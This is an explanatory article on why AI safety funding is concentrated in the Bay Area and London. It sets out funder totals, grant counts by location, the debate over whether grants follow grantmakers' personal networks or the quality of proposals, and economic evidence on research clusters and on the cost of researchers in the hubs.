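# The concentration of AI safety funding in the Bay Area and London: criticisms and replies

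## Who pays for AI safety work, and where does the money go?

AI safety is research, policy work and training meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Philanthropic funds pay for much of it, and many of the best-known groups they support are in a few American and British cities. Critics say this concentration wastes talent and narrows the field, and ask funders to support more people in continental Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Defenders reply that the money goes where the AI companies, the mentors and the strongest applicants are. Both sides rely on claims about where the money goes that are hard to check.

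The dispute is about hubs, meaning cities or regions with many AI safety organisations, their staff and their shared offices. The San Francisco Bay Area and London are the main ones; Oxford, Cambridge and Washington, D.C. are smaller. The two main hubs also have the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind in London. Some grants pay for office space in the hubs. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the field's largest funder, gave $280,000 for an office space in Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space*. Open Philanthropy's website also lists £640,000 over two years for a coworking space in London.

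### The funders

Manifund, a platform where people post grant proposals in public, keeps a digest of who gives what, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 version, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 giving | Expected in 2026 | How it finds recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly its own research, plus some open calls |
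| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | No application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Its own research, mainly for donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Open applications, part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Open applications, part-time evaluators |
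| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Calls for research proposals |
| BlueDot Impact | negligible | $11m | Open applications |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Open applications |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Public proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2m | $4m | Open applications |

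The amounts listed add up to about $566m for 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient, and about $1.85bn for 2026. Both totals are rough, because some funders give to others, so the same dollar can be counted twice, and because Coefficient's $1bn for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. Some of the funders listed also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds Coefficient with Cari Tuna, also supplied $29m of the $63m that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and SFF's original donor, supplied the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons.

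The last column matters for geography because most of the money is available only to groups that someone at the fund knows about. The six funders that take general applications (SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) expect to give a total of about $142m in 2026, which is under 8% of all the funding. Including Coefficient's open calls would raise that share, though its grants usually start from its own research.

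Several of these funders are based outside the main hubs. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and GTR belongs to a foundation in Berlin. Astralis has British and Swedish arms and focuses on Asia and Europe. Other funders have issued occasional calls for particular regions. A few smaller programmes select applicants partly by location. Manifund lists a $5m fund from the company Mercor that accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain, and a call from the Foresight Institute that strongly preferred people who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin site.

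Governments now also pay for a good deal of AI safety work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 survey built from 323 dated events, argues that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It credits $159m to the UK's AI Security Institute, $74m to the British research agency ARIA and $36.5m to Canada. These figures are useful, but the claim that public money overtook philanthropy is doubtful. The survey counts only itemised grants, which total about $335m from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026. Coefficient's main AI fund lists $324m for 2025 alone, so the survey must have missed a large part of philanthropic funding.

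The next large source of private money is also in the Bay Area. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund and that its seven co-founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the offer price. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. OpenAI's foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values at about $130bn. Olson expects Silicon Valley to become the centre of world philanthropy.

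No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups. Anthropic says much of its safety research will continue inside the company, and the only use it has named for the new fund is AI's effect on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes model safety. By November it had not published a list of recipients. It was then hiring for 15 posts, all in San Francisco.

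### Counts by place

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety grants by country or city. Published breakdowns sort the money by funder, cause or research agenda. The largest collection is Trace, a database Manifund launched in August 2026, which covers more than 4,900 grants totalling $3.5bn. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's cause labels, and that some fund totals are guesses where donors report nothing.

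In 2025, Open Philanthropy's public database listed each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, but not its location. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table has no location column either. Anyone who wants to map the grants has to look up the recipients one at a time.

The UK's Alignment Project, a partly public pooled fund whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, awarded £27m to 60 research teams in its first round. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the winners came from eight countries and the roughly 800 applications from 42. Without the number of applications and awards for each country, it is impossible to tell whether British and American teams had a higher success rate than the rest or just applied more often.

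The most detailed count of funding by place dates from 2019 and covers "community building" in effective altruism, not AI safety itself. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many early AI safety donors and researchers came from it. An anonymous analyst examined three grant channels that paid for community building, which included local groups, career advice, online forums and some research. The analyst had a stake in the matter, and told readers to assume that at least one of the channels had rejected the analyst's own application.

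The analyst assigned each published grant to one of four regions. One channel, Community Building Grants, had disclosed how many staff it funded in each group but not how much money, so the analyst divided its funding in proportion to months of staff time. For the other two channels, a grant counted as Oxford, Cambridge or London if the recipient had strong ties there, past or present, and as Bay Area only if the recipient had ties to the Bay and none to Europe.

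| | Total | Oxford, Cambridge, London | Other Europe | Bay Area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants | $1.40m | 24% | 65% | 2% | 9% |
| Meta Fund | $1.72m | 77% | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| EA Grants, first round, community projects | $0.31m | 30% | 0% | 54% | 16% |
| All three channels | $3.43m | 51% | 34% | 7% | 9% |
| Where members of the movement lived | | 11% | 32% | 10% | 46% |

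European efforts received 85% of the money, and recipients tied to Oxford, Cambridge or London received just over half. By contrast, staff in the Bay Area mostly ran the first round of EA Grants, and 56% of its community money went to Bay Area projects on "rationality", the study and teaching of better reasoning. The analyst attributed the pattern to grantmakers who knew the same people.

The figures only partly support the present complaint when compared with the last row, which is based on a 2018 survey. London and the two university cities received almost five times their share of the membership. The Bay Area received slightly less than its share, and continental Europe received about its share, if one accepts the analyst's assumption that 80% of respondents from unlisted countries were European. The "elsewhere" group received less than its share, and about two-thirds of the people in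 it were Americans living outside the Bay Area. The survey has hardly any data on Asia, Africa and Latin America, so the analysis is weak evidence about the regions critics now speak for.

The LTFF, which did fund AI safety research, came close to publishing a direct count that same year. One of its managers posted two graphs of the fund's 2019 recommendations by place, the second excluding three grants that private donors had taken over. The manager called the figures best guesses and gave no percentages in the text. An independent reviewer had also sorted the fund's grants by geography but deliberately withheld the exact shares because the sorting was informal.

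### Which city gets the credit?

The 2019 headline depends heavily on the rule for assigning a grant to a place. Among the Meta Fund's grants was $80,000 for an Oxford graduate to do research at Harvard, and under the analyst's rule this was Oxford money. Move that one grant to Massachusetts and "just over half" becomes just under half. The careers charity 80,000 Hours is a bigger case. The analyst counted it under London and Oxford, but its team worked in the Bay Area from late 2016 until April 2019, and $290,818 of its Meta Fund money arrived before it moved back. Reassigning both by where people worked on the date of the grant takes the share of Oxford, Cambridge and London from 51% to 40%, doubles the Bay Area's from 7% to 15%, and cuts Europe's from 85% to 74%. (This is a fresh calculation from the analyst's spreadsheet, and it corrects only those two recipients.)

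Classifying grants by whom the work serves would change the numbers again. The largest community grant in the first round of EA Grants, about $76,000, paid for a new version of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI. The recipient lived in the Bay Area but objected to labeling the grant that way, since people read and write on the site from anywhere. If the grant is not assigned to any region, the Bay Area's share of the round drops from 54% to 30%. The analyst also classified a second, much smaller grant for the same project inconsistently, listing it under Oxford in the regional table but under the Bay Area in the 56% figure for rationality projects.

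Current AI safety funding raises the same difficulty, with larger sums. Three grants that Coefficient made in 2025 illustrate it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group with its office space in Berkeley, received $28.7m over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, received $25.6m, also over three years. ERA, which runs research fellowships in Cambridge, received about $2.3m, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. The three total $56.6m. These grants have published amounts but are not the three largest of the year, and they include nothing from SFF, so the shares that follow cannot represent the whole field.

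The Bay Area receives 51% of this money, London 45% and Cambridge 4%, based on where grantees had their headquarters at the time of the grant. BlueDot was then based in London, but in 2026 it moved its headquarters to San Francisco, where it is building a campus for more than 200 people. Based on current headquarters, the Bay Area's share of the same grants is 96%. If the two three-year grants are spread evenly over their terms, ERA's share of one year's money rises from 4% to about 11%, because large multi-year awards are otherwise counted in full in the year the funder announces them.

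Counting by where staff work would give yet another answer, but outsiders cannot calculate it because BlueDot describes its staff as "a global team of 20" without publishing a breakdown by city. BlueDot had also made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15m by November 2026, so money that Coefficient sends to San Francisco may end up paying a student's rent in another country. The public list of these smaller grants is incomplete, so outsiders cannot trace where all the money ends up.

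The legal seat is probably the most misleading rule for small projects, though it looks like the easiest to apply because a charity has a registered address. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the "Organization" and the "Receiving Charity" in separate columns, because a group without charitable status can receive its grant through one that has it. Under this rule, a team in Kenya paid through a Californian charity would count as Californian.

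Classifying grants by the recipient's address can also understate how much funding serves people outside the hubs. Open Philanthropy listed $461,069 for Training for Good, to cover its operating costs and a fellowship in European Union technology policy. It also gave $653,072 to Tlön, which translates writing on AI safety and related subjects. The first grant mostly serves policy work in Brussels and the second serves readers of other languages, wherever the recipients are based. A defender of current funding could reasonably count both as an answer to the complaint about concentration, but a critic who wants more researchers employed outside the hubs would count neither. The place where staff work is the most relevant of these rules for a dispute about jobs and local institutions, but it also has the thinnest public record.

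Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omits a $160m grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. It also omits more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a Berkeley group, and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three grants total at least $240m, about as much as the database showed for Coefficient's main AI fund in 2026 up to November ($240.6m).

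Smaller funds' records are also incomplete. The LTFF's database lacks about 123 grants worth $4.9m. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace can itemise only 9% of an estimated $47m, and the other 91% has no named recipient or city. Gaps of this size could make even a careful count by place badly wrong. The Resolution grant alone is two-thirds as large as all of the main AI fund's publicly recorded spending for 2026.

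## Do grants follow the best work, or the people grantmakers know?

Defenders say the money goes to the strongest applicants. Critics say that grantmakers, the people who decide or advise on which applicants a fund supports, fund people in the hubs because they know them.

Critics begin by pointing to how few grantmakers there are. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) roughly estimated, in 20 minutes, that there are the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide. If they direct $1bn a year, each is responsible for $17m to $33m a year on average. Hazell had just left Coefficient, where he regularly saw the team reject or delay plausibly good proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them. By March 2026 Coefficient had paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for "active grantmaking", which means seeking out projects instead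 of waiting for applications.

Grantmakers who actively look for projects to fund tend to start with people and events they already know. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a charity funded mainly by Coefficient, describes how they find leads at conferences, in new papers and through public calls they send to relevant groups. They then judge a project by rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants, and ask the applicant's former colleagues about them. One grantmaker described his work as looking for whatever would make him say no fastest. This is a sensible way to get through many proposals, but it puts applicants at a disadvantage if nobody in the network has worked with them.

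References matter for the same reason. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists "How strongly do people they've worked with endorse them?" among the standard questions about an applicant, and an endorsement is more useful to a grantmaker who knows the endorser. Adam Shimi, then mentor coordinator at the research programme AI Safety Camp, complained in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that funding was hard to get without personal recommendations. He proposed a centre in the European Union, partly so that someone could evaluate people outside the American and British social circle. Endorsements can also help applicants raise money from other funders. Manifund gives some individuals, called regrantors, a budget to make grants, and believes that public comments from two of them probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more from SFF.

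Finally, people have to hear that money is available. The anonymous analyst who mapped community-building grants in 2019 found several calls that few outsiders could have seen:

- Community Building Grants opened its second round on a forum less than three weeks before the deadline, and told a Facebook group for organisers only in the last week.
- EA Grants held a referral round in 2018 with no public applications. It gave out about $850,000, some 80% more than the public round before it.
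- The Meta Fund advertised mainly on a forum that about 20% of the movement used. It posted in the main Facebook group, which had 53% of them, once, less than 24 hours before a deadline.

The analyst argued that all of this can happen without bad faith, because people tend to favour those they know. In the analyst's view, the harm comes when every fund relies on personal contacts and those contacts overlap.

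Grantmakers' networks aren't limited to the hubs, though. The person who ran the referral round was living in Fort Worth, Texas, at the time. A research group in Sydney has raised $150,000 on Manifund from a single regrantor, who wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group. A group far from the hubs can get money if one trusted person knows its work.

### The defenders' reply

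Joan Gass, then managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that ran Community Building Grants and EA Grants, responded to the 2019 analysis by arguing that the movement itself was concentrated. In a survey of 146 local groups that year, 53% were in Europe and 25% in the United States and Canada, against 7% in Asia, 3% in Africa and 2% in Latin America. Her staff had judged the Oxford and London groups especially strong, mainly because many of their members had gone into jobs the movement considers important. Many of the movement's organisations were also in those two cities. Gass said the concentration was partly because the movement began mostly in the US and UK, and its ideas spread first to the places with the closest ties to those countries.

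Gass also conceded that the closed rounds of EA Grants had relied too heavily on a geographically clustered network, and that the centre had missed chances to support useful work elsewhere. She wanted grantmakers to build relationships in more regions, but she did not want to discourage them from making "too many" grants to great projects in any one place. The analyst doubted that history explained so much. An early start and a cluster of organisations should also have helped the Bay Area, and elite universities should have helped the American East Coast, yet neither region got much from these channels.

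Some defenders of AI safety funders say that strong outside applicants hardly exist. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, compiled by a participant called Akash, the head of EA Funds asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the past year. When a commenter remarked that $150,000 a year would pay for three top professors in Eastern Europe, another was "pretty confident" that a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year would get it immediately. On this view, the problem is that such people don't apply. The second commenter gave no example of a professor who had applied and been funded.

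Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, offers better evidence. He accepted that a staff shortage had limited the team's grantmaking, but he said that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. This counts against the idea that many good proposals are going unfunded, though such a search can easily miss people unknown to the team and its contacts.

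The critics would also expect a lack of applications. Akash thought that many recipients of an earlier regranting programme, financed by the crypto exchange FTX, would never have thought to apply to a fund. The commenter who raised Eastern European salaries knew of people there who would make good researchers but were unaware of the field's problems or its pay. Academics outside the movement's usual circles do apply when a funder addresses them directly. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $16.6m that Open Philanthropy recommended after an open call, with recipients at Concordia University in Montreal, the University of Toronto and the Technion in Israel as well as at Stanford and Princeton, though none of them worked where salaries are comparable to Eastern Europe's.

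### What would tell the two apart

The explanations differ in what they predict at three stages.

| | If contacts decide | If quality decides | What funders publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Good ones arrive from new places once a call is widely known | Few good ones arrive from new places, however widely known the call | Occasional totals, rarely by country |
| Acceptance | Strangers do worse than acquaintances with equally good proposals | No gap between equally good proposals | One set of rates by region, from 2019 |
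| Later results | Strangers who only just won a grant do better than acquaintances who only just won one | The two do about equally well | Apparently nothing by country |

The prediction about later results follows from the one about acceptance. If grantmakers hold strangers to a higher standard than acquaintances, the strangers who barely qualify should go on to produce better results than the acquaintances who barely qualify. Average results wouldn't show this, because a few brilliant applicants who would have won grants under any system could raise either group's average.

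The 2019 acceptance rates come from Gass's reply and cover Community Building Grants only. The programme accepted 80% of applications from both the UK and the US outside the Bay Area, 65–70% from the rest of the world, 60% from continental Europe and 50% from the Bay Area. A simple preference for hubs would not produce this pattern. The analyst accepted that the rates were fairly similar, and that Europe's large share of this programme therefore came mostly from the number of Europeans applying. European groups also tended to ask for more, because national groups often wanted several staff. The programme's lead admitted not having a good understanding of why applications were distributed this way.

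The figures on personal contact are more awkward for the defenders. The lead had already spoken to about half the applicants, and 70% of those won a grant, compared with 50% of the others. Networks could explain the gap, or, as Gass suggests, a conversation could give people a better sense of the programme and whether they fit it. Separating the two explanations would require scores from someone who didn't know which applicants had spoken to the lead. The 20-point gap could also be chance if there were few applications, and Gass didn't give the number.

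A member of the Meta Fund's committee added that most of the fund's early-stage grants in the previous year had gone to people the committee met through its funding process. On the whole, the 2019 evidence suggests that networks influenced who applied more than who got funded. But it is old and of little use for judging how AI safety funders choose today.

### Forty-two countries in, eight out

The Alignment Project is the best recent test of whether people elsewhere will apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms that there were over 800 applications from 42 countries, and adds that the institute shortlisted 101 proposals. It made 60 awards, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. The count of eight winning countries comes from the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard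 AI development*.

There is clearly interest abroad, at least when a government advertises grants of up to £1m. The drop from 42 countries to eight could happen without bias if most countries sent few applications. Suppose eight countries sent nearly all the applications and the other 34 sent one each. If every application had the same 7.5% chance, those 34 countries would average two or three awards between them, and about one time in fourteen they would get none. If they had sent five each, they would average about 13 awards, and chance could not plausibly explain their getting none, though weaker proposals could. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing how many applications each country sent.

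The Alignment Project's selection process was more formal than most philanthropic grantmaking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fund had five selection criteria, was open to all nationalities and kept staff who helped applicants improve their proposals off the final assessment panel. But some rules favoured people in established institutions. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which ruled out independent researchers and most PhD students. The fund normally paid monthly in arrears, so a new group without savings would have struggled to start work. Rules like these probably disadvantage applicants more in places with few AI safety employers, even if the assessors are completely fair.

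The backers' nationalities also affected the results. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that a Canadian programme funded four projects in the round, all led by researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta. Canada's success therefore partly reflects its decision to contribute.

The awards don't settle the matter either. Five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, got two years of full-time support (ELLIS Institute, 2026), so a team outside the hubs could win. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. A separate selection board made the funding decisions under conflict-of-interest rules. Bengio is also among the most accomplished people in the field, so a grant to LawZero would be expected whether funding follows the best work or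 personal connections.

The UK AI Security Institute announced a second round for summer 2026, which could have provided a comparison. But according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely this year.

### Funders help to make the hubs

Open Philanthropy helped to make London a location for strong groups, whereas Gass's reply treats the location of such groups as something funders find when they start looking. Open Philanthropy has directed about £2.47m to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which runs a research centre and shared office for people working on AI safety. This consists of the £640,000 it recommended for the coworking space and two general support grants of £563,600 and £1,268,000. The largest grant dates from March 2025 and followed support in July 2024. Its stated purposes, in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*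 (2025), include "supporting and empowering the London AI safety community".

A researcher with a desk at LISA has colleagues who can read a draft proposal, hears about new funds early and can probably name a referee whom the grantmaker knows. Their next application may be better than one from a researcher working alone in Warsaw or Nairobi, and a grantmaker who prefers it may be judging correctly. But part of the difference comes from advantages that an earlier grant paid for.

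Early grants to training programmes can also shape who gets funded later. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive on a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. It was then a side project of students connected to a Stanford group, and its first cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now have around 100, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Hazell presents this as a grantmaking success, and it is one. But a small grant to students near San Francisco also produced many of the people who now look like the natural recipients of further grants. Funders made few similar grants elsewhere, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

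Hubs also form for reasons other than funding. London had Google DeepMind before it had LISA. One commenter on the 2019 analysis argued that the most dedicated and capable people move to hubs of their own accord, and that grants follow them. The analyst replied by asking whether the hubs would attract so many people if more funding were available elsewhere. Both could be right, since people move for jobs and funders pay for many of those jobs.

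This circularity weakens Gass's argument but does not refute it. The strength of applicants in London or the Bay Area can be a good reason to fund them today, but it is poor evidence that the same money would have achieved less in another city. The circularity also limits what the missing acceptance figures could show, because even a fair panel would give more grants to places where earlier grants had already paid for offices, training and experienced colleagues.

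## Is a researcher in a hub worth the higher cost?

Pay and rents are high in San Francisco and London, so the same money supports fewer people there than in Warsaw or Nairobi. Even a fair grantmaker would have to decide whether researchers in a hub are worth the extra cost. Defenders of funding hubs answer that researchers there achieve more. This could be true because hubs attract better researchers, or because the same researcher does better work after moving to one. Economists call the second effect agglomeration, the gain in productivity from working near others in the same field.

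The distinction matters when a funder is deciding whether to pay for someone's move or for an office in a new city, because the funder needs to know how much the location itself improves the work. A funder choosing between two applicants can ignore it and consider only who will do the better work.

### What a hub offers

Defenders of the hubs argue that safety research is of little use if the frontier labs ignore it, and that researchers who live nearby can meet lab staff, learn what problems they face and recruit some of them. In an online debate about whether effective altruism should shift its American centre to the East Coast, one commenter thought anyone who considers AI the most pressing risk should therefore favour the Bay Area. Another replied that AI research is more scattered than that. DeepMind works mostly in London, Google's and Meta's other AI researchers are spread over many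 sites, and only one of the top 20 universities in a ranking for AI was in the Bay Area, against five on the East Coast and seven in China. University rankings matter for finding researchers and supervisors, but not for influencing frontier labs.

Closeness to governments is a separate argument, which supports London but not San Francisco. Someone who advises Congress gains from living in Washington, and someone who works with the UK AI Security Institute gains from living in London. By the same reasoning, funders should want people in Brussels, where the European Union makes its AI rules, and in other capitals with few AI safety groups.

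Most newcomers to a hub probably notice the mentors and jobs first. An experienced researcher can suggest a problem or point out a dead end before a student wastes three months on it, and many researchers with that experience work in the hubs. Employers there can meet candidates before hiring them, and a researcher whose grant runs out can look for another post without moving house. Researchers also exchange ideas informally, hearing about unpublished results over lunch or learning that someone nearby has already tried their experiment.

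Organisations seem to value being in a hub highly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, considered leaving Berkeley for Bellingham, a small city in Washington State, partly to save money. According to a commenter in the East Coast debate, it dropped the plan because the established community was too important to leave. This is some evidence that an organisation loses something valuable by leaving a hub on its own, but it doesn't show that Berkeley is a better place for the work than Bellingham would be if everyone moved together.

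### What inventors and academics gain from moving

Economists have measured agglomeration mostly through patents. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used patents filed in the United States between 1971 and 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors. He defined a cluster as one research field in one city and measured its size by the other inventors patenting there. He tested whether inventors patented more when their cluster was larger, controlling for city, field, employer and each inventor's lasting traits.

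Moretti found that doubling the size of a cluster goes with about 5% more patents per inventor, and a tenfold increase with about 17% more (an elasticity of 0.0676). He also reported that inventors who moved to larger clusters produced better patents. His data show that concentration is common in technical fields, at least within the United States, where the ten largest clusters had 69% of inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors.

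This correlation could arise because promising inventors move to big clusters, or because something else, such as a local subsidy, attracts inventors and also raises their output. Moretti ran two further tests to rule these out. He tracked inventors before and after they moved between cities. He also used changes in the number of inventors that firms employed in other cities to predict changes in the local cluster, since a local subsidy should not affect hiring elsewhere.

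Both tests had serious errors. The economist Michael Wiebe (2026) showed that the first test did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When he corrected it, the effect disappeared. In the second, a coding mistake made Moretti's program subtract one city's figures from another's instead of comparing the same city over time. The corrected estimate was not statistically significant. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original study, published Wiebe's comment on it in July 2026.

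The comment is directly connected to AI safety funding. Wiebe explains in *Moretti replication published in AER* that Coefficient Giving hired him to do a small extension of Moretti's paper because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing policy grants. He listed ten problems and advised readers not to change their minds much because of the paper.

Clusters may still have an effect despite Wiebe's corrections. The basic correlation remains, at 0.0588 in a version of the data that others can reproduce, and he notes that wrongly recorded moves could be hiding a real gain. He also found that the link between cluster size and patenting was much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti had reported, which would support the defenders' case if the link is causal. But his correction on patent quality counts against the defenders. Moretti had calculated citations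 per patent in a way that gave enormous weight to whether a patent was ever cited. Using more conventional methods, Wiebe found that patents from larger clusters received fewer citations each, possibly because big firms there file weak patents for use in lawsuits.

Newer research also supports agglomeration. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) studied how the arrival of top inventors affects local inventors. They used American state taxes and local characteristics to isolate arrivals unrelated to how well the local inventors were already doing. Local inventors became more productive, and the gains extended beyond the newcomers' own organisations and co-inventors. Defenders have this kind of benefit in mind when they talk about ideas circulating in a hub. The finding could also support sending a few outstanding researchers to new cities, where they might raise the output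 of the people around them.

Patents are a poor measure of safety research, though. AI safety researchers mostly produce papers, software, tests of models and advice, which they hope others will copy freely, whereas companies file patents when they expect to gain from owning an idea. The inventors Moretti studied also worked before 2008, without today's video calls and shared code, and in fields far larger than AI safety. The same mechanisms may apply to safety researchers, who also learn from colleagues, but the percentages may differ.

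Studies of academics are more relevant here. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compared academics who changed institution with similar ones who stayed, using a matched sample of 27,348. After a move, publications were 0.6% lower and citation impact was about 3% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error allow for average gains of up to about 1% in publications and 8% in citation impact. However, some academics moved to stronger departments and others to weaker ones, so gains and losses could have cancelled out. The analysis also excluded 46% of movers because they had no comparable colleague.

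*Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) found clear gains in citations after researchers moved. They published more papers in the year of the move, but in the long term their output differed little from that of similar researchers who stayed. The extra citations could mean that their work improved or that more people had heard of them.

Some evidence favours working in the same place, but not any particular place. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents. It counted a team as remote if its members were in different cities (Axios, *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas*, 2023). It called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on. Teams in one place more often produced disruptive ideas, while remote teams tended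 to develop existing ones. By this definition, five researchers who share an office in Tübingen are an on-site team, while a collaboration between Berkeley and London is remote. The finding is a reason to fund whole teams instead of isolated individuals, but those teams could be almost anywhere.

### A reviewer's preference for groups outside the Bay

Hardly anyone in AI safety has tried to compare locations directly. The closest thing is an exchange about the annual reviews that an analyst writing as Larks published from 2016 to 2021. To help donors decide where to give, Larks read each AI safety organisation's research and compared it with its budget. From 2018, Larks also expressed a mild preference in the reviews for funding projects outside the Bay Area.

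In the 2021 review, Larks called the Bay Area extremely expensive, but gave no figures. Larks also called it dysfunctional "both politically and socially", and said it seemed to attract strange people and cult-like groups, though those doing useful AI work seemed better than the surrounding community. Larks thought centralisation was bad in general, would have preferred almost any other centre to Berkeley, and accused some funders of being biased towards the Bay, like venture capitalists who invest close to home.

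A commenter objected that general complaints about rent and culture were weak evidence because people could compare results. They could compare OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, or Open Philanthropy's research team with institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. Researchers don't choose employers at random, but the commenter thought the comparison was meaningful because enough of them had worked on both sides. The commenter added that the Bay had by far the world's best record of producing technology companies and was among the top five regions for science.

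Larks doubted that the comparison would work, because the sample was small and the data messy. More importantly, Larks argued that location only helps a donor guess at qualities they can't observe, and adds almost nothing once they have read five years of a group's papers. Larks also suspected, without having checked, that the reviews had supported Bay Area organisations more often than others. The commenter agreed with most of this, but asked how much better or worse Larks would expect a new organisation to be if it started in the Bay.

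Funders considering new places often have to judge groups that have no papers to read, so they have to rely on something else, and location is easy to use. Larks argued that young organisations should get their money from people who know them well, with strangers taking over once there are results to judge. This is sensible, but it brings back the reliance on personal contacts. The proposed comparison wouldn't have helped a new group in Nairobi either, however large and careful it was, because it would have compared two hubs, California and southern England.

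### Three professors for the price of one researcher

A commenter in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* argued that grants go much further outside expensive cities, saying that $150,000 a year could pay three top professors in Eastern Europe. The commenter's group was therefore thinking of opening research hubs in cheaper cities.

Another participant replied that skilled people compare a salary with their other offers, not just with the local cost of living. Housing around Dallas, for example, costs a third to a fifth of what it does in the Bay Area, so $150,000 buys a very comfortable life there, but a good engineer can earn more. Some professors might accept less because they have families, like their independence or believe in the cause, but this participant wouldn't want a funding strategy to depend on people taking far less than they could get elsewhere. The advocate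 of Eastern Europe answered that people there usually can't find such highly paid work. AI safety jobs also tend to allow remote work and, in the advocate's experience, have a better culture than most universities.

Both descriptions are probably true of some people. A mathematics professor who wants to stay in Kraków may have no offer near $50,000, while a machine learning engineer in the same city may have several well above it. A funder who bases pay on the average local salary will tend to lose the engineer.

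The other reply was that mentors and managers have limited time for supervision, and that paying someone to pursue their own research costs much less overall than paying someone who also needs oversight. The table illustrates this with invented but plausible figures. Each row gives the yearly cost of one researcher, and the last column shows how much more the hub researcher must produce for the funder to get equal value.

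| Assumption | Hub | Elsewhere | Output needed in the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries only | $150,000 | $50,000 | 3 times as much |
| Supervision adds $50,000 to each | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 times as much |
| As in the row above, but rival offers raise the outside salary to $100,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | 1.33 times as much |

Supervision lowers the cost ratio because, in this example, it costs the same in both places. If supervising someone far away cost $150,000 a year instead of $50,000, while the outside salary stayed at $50,000, the two researchers would cost the same and the case for the cheaper city would disappear. If the researchers were professors who needed no supervision, the ratio would return to three.

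Agglomeration alone is unlikely to produce gains of this size. Under Moretti's original estimate, before Wiebe's corrections, a researcher who moves to a cluster ten times as large produces 17% more. A gain of 33% would require a cluster about 70 times as large, and doubling the researcher's output would require one about 28,000 times as large. These calculations stretch a formula for patents well beyond the data behind it. Including the benefit to colleagues adds little, since at the same elasticity a newcomer raises their combined output by about 7% of what one researcher produces.

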